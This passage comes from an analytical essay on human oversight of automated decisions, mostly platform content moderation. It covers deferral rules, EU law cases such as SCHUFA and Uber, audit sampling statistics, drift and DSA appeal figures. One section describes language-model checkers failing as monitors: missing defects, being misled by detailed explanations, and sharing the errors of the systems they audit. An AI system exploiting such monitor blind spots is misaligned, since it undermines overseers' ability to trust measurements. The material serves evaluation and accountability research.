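Reviewing the 20,000 least certain cases removes 5,000 errors, or one for every four reviews. Reviewing the next 80,000 removes only 1,600, or one for every 50. Reviewing the remaining 900,000 adds 4,500 errors, because people are slightly worse than the program on easy cases. For a platform that makes a billion decisions a day, raising the share reviewed from 2 to 10 per cent would require about 222,000 more reviewers if each case took one minute.

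A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women provides some evidence that allocating reviewers' time by risk score can work. In the trial, whose results Veronica Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, a program scored mammograms for risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk ones, and one radiologist read most of the others. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Using the program cut readings by 44 per cent, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the comparison group. However, at least one radiologist normally still read each mammogram, so the trial does not show that a hospital could safely leave low-risk cases to the program.

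Under deferral, people never see the program's confident errors. The invented example has 4,500 of these per million decisions, and they would remain even if reviewers decided every referred case correctly. At a billion decisions a day, that is 4.5 million errors a day. The removal of the Brazilian breast cancer post was one such error. People who use new code words benefit from this weakness, because a message that the program confidently scores as harmless is not sent to a reviewer.

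Deferral can also increase group bias. If a classifier mislabels posts in a dialect with high confidence, speakers of that dialect will get fewer reviews than people whose posts it classifies with low confidence, although they need reviews more. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed a method in which a program learns from past decisions which cases a particular reviewer is likely to judge better than it does. But it can learn this about high-confidence cases only if reviewers have decided some of them, so the organisation has to send reviewers some cases that it would not send if it deferred only uncertain ones.

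Reviewers' workload can also change suddenly. If war breaks out and the share of posts the program can't classify confidently rises from 2 to 6 per cent, a platform with enough reviewers for 2 per cent must either let the queue grow or let the program decide two-thirds of those posts.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people usually cannot do what these policies expect of them, as his experiments with Chen had suggested. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency worried about a program's errors can adopt it anyway and point to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame that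 official.

State laws required a doctor to review rejections made on medical grounds, and Cigna's rejections carried a doctor's signature. If the reporting is accurate, the requirement gave patients very little protection and made the rejections look like medical decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the position of these doctors a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

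Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan. Under such a rule, Robodebt's designers would have had to explain in advance why an annual average was adequate evidence of a debt.

His criticism is strong against rules that only require a person somewhere in the process, but weaker against human review in general, since the Allegheny staff did catch wrong scores. Removing oversight rules would not by itself create the institutions he wants. A person who loses an income may also reasonably want someone to listen to her, even if a program would make slightly fewer mistakes on average.

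### Automated decisions under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples include refusing credit and rejecting a job application. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

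Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a person at the end. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave a bank a low score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant would lose the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the bank could say a person had made it.

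In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about automated decisions. The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to France's privacy regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator's summary, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

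Uber disputes parts of this and has appealed. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the amount on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. According to the authority, as reported in Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, Uber has since changed its practices.

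The absence of a human reviewer mattered in cases of suspected fraud, where the system flagged drivers who appeared to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A location record can show that a driver took a longer route, but not whether he was cheating or avoiding a closed road. As in Michigan, the accusation depended on intent, and a driver could have explained the route in a short conversation.

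Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* links the decision to the SCHUFA ruling and reports the authority's view that human review must be able to change the outcome. The National Law Review similarly advises companies that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough. The reviewer needs enough information, and the authority and ability to depart from the recommendation.

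Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. The law counts many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, but not ordinary content moderation. The EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027.

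Being aware of automation bias may not help much. The participants in the confirmation bias studies knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but doing research still made them more confident in its wrong answers. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could therefore meet its wording with well-trained staff who almost never reverse a decision.

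California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone applies a similar principle to employment. An employer might try to satisfy the ban by having a manager sign whatever the program recommends, so its effect will depend on whether courts examine what the manager actually did, as Drozd was prepared to do in the Cigna case.

### What "meaningful" review could mean

A reviewer's reversal rate is weak evidence of whether the review is meaningful. Someone who reverses one decision in a thousand may be carefully checking the decisions of an excellent program or approving almost everything from a bad one. An organisation can test its reviewers by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

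Measuring a catch rate of about 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes roughly

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = 92

planted errors. If one case in 50 is a plant, a reviewer who handles 360 cases a day will have seen enough in 13 working days. The organisation should also measure how often she wrongly reverses correct decisions, since both rates determine whether review helps. Planted errors may improve attention as well, because they make errors less rare. They cost some reviewing time, and they work best for clear mistakes. For borderline threats, the people who design the test may disagree about which answer is wrong.

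Even with a careful test, people could not review everything. In the earlier example of a platform with a billion posts a day, the classifier removed about 1.9 million. Spending five minutes on each removal would take about 26,000 reviewers a day, slightly fewer than spending one minute on each of 1 per cent of all posts. The people whose posts were removed would get a proper review, but nobody would check the 998 million posts that the system left up, including 100,000 violations. Five minutes would also be too short for some disputes about context and much longer than most spam needs.

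The platform could instead spend more time on the decisions that do the most harm when they are wrong, such as closing an account that someone depends on for a living. Uber's own figure suggests that some are few enough to review thoroughly. At an hour each, one person working six hours a day could have reviewed all 126 deactivations over low ratings in 21 days.

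## Checking the whole system by sampling

Reviewing every removal on a platform with a billion posts a day would take about 26,000 people. Nine people could estimate in a month what share of the removals were wrong, by drawing some at random, labelling them and counting the mistakes. The number they have to label is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share of removals they expect to be correct, d is the margin of error they will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. In mid-2026 Meta put its precision on Facebook at around 91 per cent. Estimating such a figure to within half a percentage point takes

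1.96² × 0.91 × 0.09 / 0.005² ≈ 12,600

labels, or 1,050 hours of work at five minutes each. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

The number of decisions does not appear in the formula, because a removal drawn at random has the same 91 per cent chance of being correct whether it comes from a million removals or a billion. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by multiplying the variance by 1 − n/N, where N is the total. With that adjustment, the team needs about 7,700 labels for 20,000 removals, 12,400 for a million and 12,600 for a billion.

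The sample has to be random. Appealed removals would be a biased sample, because people probably appeal more often when they have a good case.

Meta measures precision in this way:

1. It draws a sample of the items it acted on across Facebook or Instagram, in several languages.
2. People label each item as violating or not.
3. A second person may label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if the first two disagree.
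4. Meta takes the share labelled as violating as its precision and expresses the uncertainty as a 95 per cent range.

Meta gives 98 to 99 per cent as an example of such a range, which would take about 2,300 labels. Its description of the method doesn't include a sample size, and it reports its headline figures of 91 per cent for Facebook and 92 for Instagram without a range, so readers can't tell whether the two platforms really differed.

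### Small groups and rare errors

A platform that has 20 policy areas and covers the European Union's 24 official languages has 480 combinations of language and policy area. Measuring precision in each to within half a percentage point takes about 6 million labels, or 500,000 hours at five minutes per label. Accepting a margin of five points cuts this to about 60,000 labels, but makes it hard to distinguish a precision of 91 per cent in one language from 87 per cent in another.

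Spreading labels evenly across groups also makes the overall estimate less accurate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group and 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to the groups' sizes. A platform that wants good figures both for Maltese and overall has to pay for enough labels to produce both.

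Some users can therefore get worse service than the average suggests. In November 2026 a Meta spokesperson said that its newer AI systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10 per cent more violations, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. The employees who complained about the systems' performance outside English could still be right. Suppose people made 900 mistakes in the main languages and 100 in smaller ones, while the AI made 720 and 150. The AI would make 13 per cent fewer mistakes in total but 50 per cent more in the smaller languages.

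Rare errors are also hard to measure by sampling. If 3,000 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be 0.1 per cent, which would mean a million errors in a billion decisions. At that rate, the chance of drawing 3,000 correct decisions is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n after n cases without an error.

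Missed violations are the hardest to count. The classifier in the earlier example left up 998 million posts a day, and about one in 10,000 of them broke the rules. A random sample of 12,600 of these posts would contain one or two violations. To estimate the number of misses to within 10%, people would have to label about 3.8 million posts.

### Looking for missed violations

Meta samples views instead of posts when it estimates prevalence, which it describes as the views of violating content that it failed to prevent. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. This directs labels to what people saw, but it assumes that harm is proportional to views, so a threat that only its target reads counts as a single view.

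Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, samples posts so that each one's chance of selection depends on both its views and a classifier's risk score (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Analysts then weight each sampled post to cancel out its extra chance of selection, so the classifier affects which posts are sampled without deciding what counts as a violation.

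In a simplified example, a million posts each get the same number of views. A classifier gives 10,000 of them high scores, and 500 of these break the rules. Of the 990,000 with low scores, 198 break the rules. A random sample of 2,000 posts would contain one or two violations. If staff instead label 1,000 posts from each group, they will find about 50 violations among the high scores. Each labelled post in that group represents ten, so the estimate for the group is about 500 violations.

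The method is still least precise for violations in the low-scoring group. Each labelled post there stands for 990, and about four samples in five will contain no violation, giving an estimate of zero instead of 198. Most of the others will contain one, giving an estimate of 990. The estimates are right on average over many days, though, and Pinterest's system flags those that depend on a few heavily weighted posts.

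Searching this way is still better than relying on complaints. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people who look for forbidden content do not report it. The same daily sample can also be broken down in many ways, such as by country or by the age of the content, although the estimate for each group has a wider margin of error than the overall estimate.

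### Correcting for labelling mistakes

A 95 per cent range covers the luck of the draw but not the labellers' own mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that labellers recognise, and specificity is the share of innocent items that they recognise as innocent. If the true share of violations in the sample is θ, labellers will mark

observed share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

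as violations. Rearranging gives

θ = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The table applies it to a platform whose labellers agree with 91 per cent of its removals.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True precision | Wrongful removals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 91.0% | 90,000 |
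| 95% | 90% | 95.3% | 47,000 |
| 99% | 70% | 88.4% | 116,000 |

In the second row, for instance, the true precision is (0.91 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.953, so careless labelling made the platform look worse than it was. The third row could describe labellers who know that the platform removed an item and tend to agree, which makes the platform look better than it is. Hiding the original decision from them would reduce this bias.

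The correction matters most for prevalence. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1 per cent of views are of violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless views, roughly half of the apparent violations are false. The formula can correct for these only with an accurate estimate of the labeller's false positive rate. By the rule of three, if the labeller made no mistakes on 3,000 harmless posts, we could conclude only that this rate is probably no higher than 0.1 per cent. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction when false positives reach about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

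For judgement-type decisions, someone also has to supply the answers used to measure sensitivity and specificity. Pinterest uses its own policy experts. If such experts would split 60 to 40 on the post about the train, the correction moves the estimate closer to the majority's view but does not settle whether the post was a threat.

### AI systems as checkers

Pinterest uses a large language model to label its daily samples. Dobi and colleagues say that this made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, with decisions of comparable quality. Before using the model for a policy, the company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human labels. Outsiders cannot check these claims because Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential. But the system has run daily for over a year, while people alone had managed only infrequent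 studies.

An AI checker may not reduce the number of human labels needed, because people have to measure its error rates first. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairings per set. Only six pairings on the first set, and none on the second, which included images, would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit by people. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 per cent of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as auditing without it. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

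These calculations are for a single audit. A company that uses the same checker every day can reuse one calibration for many measurements, as long as neither the model nor the content changes much. This reuse probably explains most of the difference between Pinterest's experience and the benchmark results.

Some automated checks miss many of the problems that people find. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality checks on a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, and the automated checks had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the check that passes or fails the software raised no alarm.

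The language model doing the checking had recorded many such problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the basket. Its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. These scores did not affect the pass-or-fail check, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

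The result therefore reflects how people had connected the parts more than what a language model can notice. However, the defects that the checks missed most often did require context to detect. One customer asked what was in the basket, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. A checker that reads only the last reply cannot detect the danger. Human review was also imperfect. When two people separately labelled the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged.

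Rogan and Gladen's correction cannot recover the true defect rate from a check that never flags anything. When the share of items flagged is zero, the formula gives zero or less, however many defects there are.

Other checkers reject good work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. They varied the account reviewers saw of how the first model had reached its recommendation, from none to a detailed list of steps it claimed to have taken. The reviewers caught at least 99 per cent of the errors under every condition, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39 per cent with no account to 60 per cent with a detailed one.

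The effect varied greatly between models. One Qwen model's rate of wrongful rejections rose from 58 to 96 per cent as the account became more elaborate, and the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name also sharply reduced wrongful rejections, because many had occurred when a model could not tell which restaurant a review described. The percentages may not carry over to moderation, because there were only 19 tasks, all about restaurants and all with the evidence in view.

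Even so, the experiment shows how a checker can distort a measurement. Suppose 91 per cent of a system's decisions are correct, and a checker rejects every wrong decision but also 39 per cent of the correct ones. Measured precision is then about 56 per cent. If engineers add longer explanations and the checker starts to reject 60 per cent of the correct ones, measured precision falls to 36 per cent, although no decision has changed.

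The most serious risk is that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a platform's model misses violations that account for 1,000 of every million views. An independent checker with a recall of 90 per cent would find 900 of those views. A checker based on the same model would find far fewer, because the model has already scored these posts as harmless. If it found 200, measured prevalence would be 0.02 per cent when the true figure was 0.1 per cent. Buying the checker from another developer helps only partly, since models from different companies share many errors.

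In March 2026 Meta said that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08 per cent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025. Meta attributed the fall to language models closing gaps in enforcement, and the fall may well be real. But if similar models removed the posts and labelled the sample, part of the apparent fall could be violations that both missed. Meta could test this by having people label the same sample without seeing the AI's answers.

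### Staged release, drift and rollback

Sampling can also limit the damage from a bad update. In a staged release, engineers first run the new version alongside the old one without acting on its decisions, then let it decide a small share of cases, and extend it only if the results hold up. During the first stage, they can label fewer posts by checking only those on which the versions disagree, because a mistake that both make doesn't affect the comparison. However, they won't find those shared mistakes this way.

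Suppose an update would double wrongful removals on the platform with a billion posts a day. It would add about a million wrongful removals a day if applied to every post, but about 10,000 if applied to a random 1 per cent. If the update raised the wrongful share of removals from 9 to 18 per cent, labelling about 220 removals from each version would probably be enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise from 9 to 10 per cent would take about 13,500 from each. Harm confined to one small language could go unnoticed at every stage of the release.

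Staff have to keep monitoring a system after its release, as Meta says it does, because accuracy can change even when nobody edits the program. Engineers call this drift. It can happen when users invent new code words, a war changes what people post, or a supplier updates the language model behind the system.

Suppose staff label 400 removals a day from a system whose precision is normally 91 per cent, and they investigate if the daily figure falls below about 86.7 per cent, three standard deviations lower. They will almost certainly notice a fall to 80 per cent on the first day. If precision falls only to 89 per cent, each day's sample has about a 7 per cent chance of triggering an investigation, so staff would do better to combine several weeks of labels.

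Counts of removals and complaints need no labelling and can reveal a sudden fault within hours. They are harder to interpret, because a change in the counts may reflect real events instead of a change in the software. Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content in the first half of 2026 to real events. When Pinterest's system detects an unusual weekly change, it alerts an employee. Before staff accept the change as real, they have the same posts labelled again and send the most influential ones to policy experts. If the labeller was at fault, they correct the figures for the affected days.

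Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the program. Engineers need to have kept that version, and it may handle recent scams or slang less well. They also need a record of which version decided each case, because rolling back does not restore the posts that the newer version removed. An alarm does not help if nobody acts on it, as Meta's slow response to the alert about the Colombian police cartoon showed.

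### What outsiders can check

Besides the EU's public database of moderation decisions, outsiders can use the largest platforms' regular reports, which give totals. Since the second half of 2025, these reports have had to follow a common format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said this would make platforms easier to compare and allow the reports to be checked against the database.

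Trujillo and colleagues ran such a check and found that the two sources often did not match. The table gives each source's count of the actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms in the second half of 2025. The two counts should be the same.

| Platform | Database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
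| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams within a company prepare the two sets of figures. X scored lowest of the eight platforms for the quality of its database entries but tied for the highest score for its report.

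The labels for automation were also contradictory. X marked nearly all its decisions in the database as made without automation, yet it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, and Trujillo and colleagues consider that combination implausible. Pinterest labelled 99 per cent of its decisions in the database as partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. Without reliable labels, an outsider cannot tell whether an error rate measures mistakes made by people, by software or by both.

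Platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official language. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which is credited with figures for 22 languages in one passage and criticised for reporting by country in another. Country figures are a poor substitute because Belgium, for example, has three official languages and many residents post in others.

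Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks on the files before publication. These changes would make the figures more consistent but would not show whether the decisions were right. The database describes each decision without including the post, so outsiders cannot label a sample themselves. An independent auditor with access to the posts could measure a platform's overall precision to within half a percentage point with about 12,600 labels. This would be cheap for a regulator, so the main obstacle is getting access to the posts.

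### Overseeing the system or the decision

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that lawmakers had wrongly pictured moderation as a series of small court cases, each with a rule, a ruling and an appeal. On a large platform, errors are certain, and reducing one kind usually means accepting more of another. The most important choices are therefore made before anyone judges a post: how to word the rules, where to set the thresholds and how many staff to hire for each language. Hearing complaints one at a time rarely changes those choices, and the people who complain are not a representative sample of those affected.

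Douek wanted regulation to focus on how platforms run the whole system. Among other things, she proposed that platforms separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and political relations, regularly publish moderation plans and keep records of how they make decisions. The Colombian cartoon supports her argument, because successful appeals did not stop the bank from removing new copies.

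A good average does not help a person the system has judged wrongly. If a platform raised its precision from 91 to 95 per cent, wrongful removals would fall by almost half for the same number of removals, but a shop owner among the remaining 5 per cent would still lose her page. If auditors sampled 12,600 of 100 million removals, the chance that they would review her case would be about one in 7,900. Even if they reviewed it, she would benefit only if the platform reversed the mistakes its auditors found.

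Douek's argument is strongest for small, frequent decisions, where adjusting a threshold can help more people than rehearing every complaint. It is much weaker when one decision can take away someone's livelihood or damage their reputation. The two British men whom Instagram wrongly accused over child sexual abuse needed someone to look at their accounts, because improving the platform's average accuracy would not have restored them.

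## Appeals against automated decisions

Someone who appeals against a decision asks the organisation, or an outside body, to decide the case again. The two British men whom Instagram wrongly accused over child sexual abuse got their accounts back after the BBC took up their cases. Appeals are supposed to correct such errors for people who have no journalist to help them.

An appeal can correct a single decision and also reveal a fault that affects other people. For an appeal to correct a decision, the person affected first has to know about it. A shop owner whose page has vanished needs to know which post allegedly broke which rule, or she can only guess at what to dispute. She also needs a way to add evidence that the program didn't have, for instance that a hacker wrote the post. Whoever hears the appeal must have the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

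To correct the fault behind a wrong decision, someone must also pass the result of the appeal to the people who maintain the model, threshold or policy. Nearly every appeal over the Colombian police cartoon succeeded, but Meta's image bank kept removing new copies.

### Who appeals

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the organisation reverses. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calls it the closest thing European law provides to a self-graded error rate. It is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because people who appeal differ from people who don't.

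Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 10 per cent of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 5 per cent of the 1,000 wrongful removals, or 50, and 1 per cent of the 9,000 correct ones, or 90. If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they overturn 50 of the 140 removals, or 36 per cent. This overturn rate is more than three times the error rate, and 950 wrongful removals remain in place.

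If e is the error rate, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal and b the same share for rightly removed posts, then

overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

This equals e only when a and b are the same. The table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Error rate | Wrongly removed who appeal | Rightly removed who appeal | Appeals per 10,000 removals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
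|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 140 | 50 | 36% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 290 | 200 | 69% |
| 2% | 5% | 1% | 108 | 10 | 9% |
| 2% | 27% | 1% | 152 | 54 | 36% |

The first and last platforms have the same overturn rate, although one makes five times as many mistakes as the other. A platform can also lower its overturn rate without improving its decisions, by making appeals so easy that more users who broke the rules appeal.

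Reviewers' mistakes distort the figure further. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverse 2 per cent of the correct decisions, about 32 of the 140 appeals in the first row succeed, and the overturn rate falls to 23 per cent.

People who do not appeal a decision do not necessarily accept it. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70 per cent of them.

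### Complaints to the largest platforms

Maynard compiled the complaints that very large platforms reported under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decision in 39.1 per cent of them. The European Commission reports 165 million appealed decisions since the Act began to apply, with a reversal rate of 30 per cent.

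The third column of the table below gives a rough ratio of complaints to the actions that each platform reported taking on its own initiative for breaches of its terms in the same half-year.

| Platform | Complaints | Complaints per 100 actions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 6 | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 16 | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 23 | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 4 | 30.1% |
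| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 11.8% |

People who reported a post and want it removed can also complain, so the share of removals that users appealed is lower than the third column suggests. Shopping services reversed far more of their decisions: 67.1 per cent at Amazon, 90.3 per cent at Google Shopping and 93.5 per cent at SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

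YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its decisions are better, its reviewers are stricter or its users complain more freely. Some evidence supports the last explanation. The Act lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who keep filing plainly unfounded ones, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions.

Figures for individual policies show the same problem more clearly. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives counts for ordinary posts, excluding advertisements and shop listings, in the EU in the first half of 2025. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

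| Policy | Removed automatically | Appealed | Successful appeals | Restored on appeal, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
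| All policies | 81% | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

Nearly all appeals against Facebook's removals under its cybersecurity policy succeeded, compared with about one in nine under its hateful conduct policy. Yet Facebook restored the same share of removed posts under both policies, because users appealed hateful conduct removals about eight times as often. The figures are approximate because some appeals concern posts that Facebook removed before January.

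Appeals failed most often in the areas that depend most on interpretation. One possible reason is that people made most of the removals for bullying and for violence and incitement, and they may have been more accurate than the software. Users may also appeal because they disagree with a rule they did break, and reviewers may uphold the original decision when they find a case doubtful. A user who loses an appeal over a post such as "I know which train you take home" does not learn from the result which of these explanations applies.

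Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of all automated removals that it later restored, whether or not anyone appealed. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9 per cent in Slovenian to 24.7 per cent in Maltese. Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error, and that some posts removed in error are never restored.

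The share of removed posts that Facebook restores depends on how often users appeal as well as how often its software is wrong, so a share four times higher in Maltese would not show that the software is four times worse in that language. Suppose it wrongly removes 10 per cent of the posts it acts on in each of two languages, and users get a post back only by appealing. If 40 per cent of those affected appeal in one language and 10 per cent in the other, the restored shares are 4 and 1 per cent. People who rarely appeal, perhaps because they cannot read the notice, would then appear to be better served.

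### What European law requires

Platforms must send statements of reasons to the users affected, as well as file them in a public database, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the platform must explain in each statement which legal ground or term of service it relied on, what facts it based the decision on, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the result.

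Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform then left up can also complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The Act lets a program make the first decision alone and requires human involvement only if someone complains, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain automated decisions from the outset.

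That rule allows very little human involvement. Meta's median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours. Most people therefore get an answer quickly, but the median doesn't show how long anyone spent on their case or what information that person had. An employee who supervises thousands of automated answers a day might satisfy the rule's wording while having as little influence on them as Cigna's doctors had on the claims they signed.

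In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaching the Digital Services Act because Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, this was because the appeals did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and Meta has the right to answer it.

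Evidence from the user can matter a great deal. Suppose 36 per cent of the people who appeal against a ban are innocent. Of these, 60 per cent can produce a checkable record, such as a login from another country just before the offending post, and 5 per cent of the guilty can fake one. Among the appeals with such a record, the share from innocent people is

0.36 × 0.60 / (0.36 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.05) = 87 per cent.

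Among the rest it is 19 per cent. A form without space for evidence treats both kinds of appeal alike.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost. It must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision, and the user can still go to court.

Very few people take a dispute with a platform to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes against very large platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves. The outside bodies decided 85.5 per cent of the completed disputes against the platform, which seems to reflect very badly on the original decisions.

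Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* suggests another explanation. The Centre, one of these bodies, received over 24,000 disputes in the year, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the post. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default, without having seen the post.

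| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Where the Centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. Adding the default decisions would raise that to 88 per cent, and Maynard's 85.5 per cent probably includes many similar decisions. Default decisions are evidence that platforms did not cooperate, but they do not show whether a post broke the rules.

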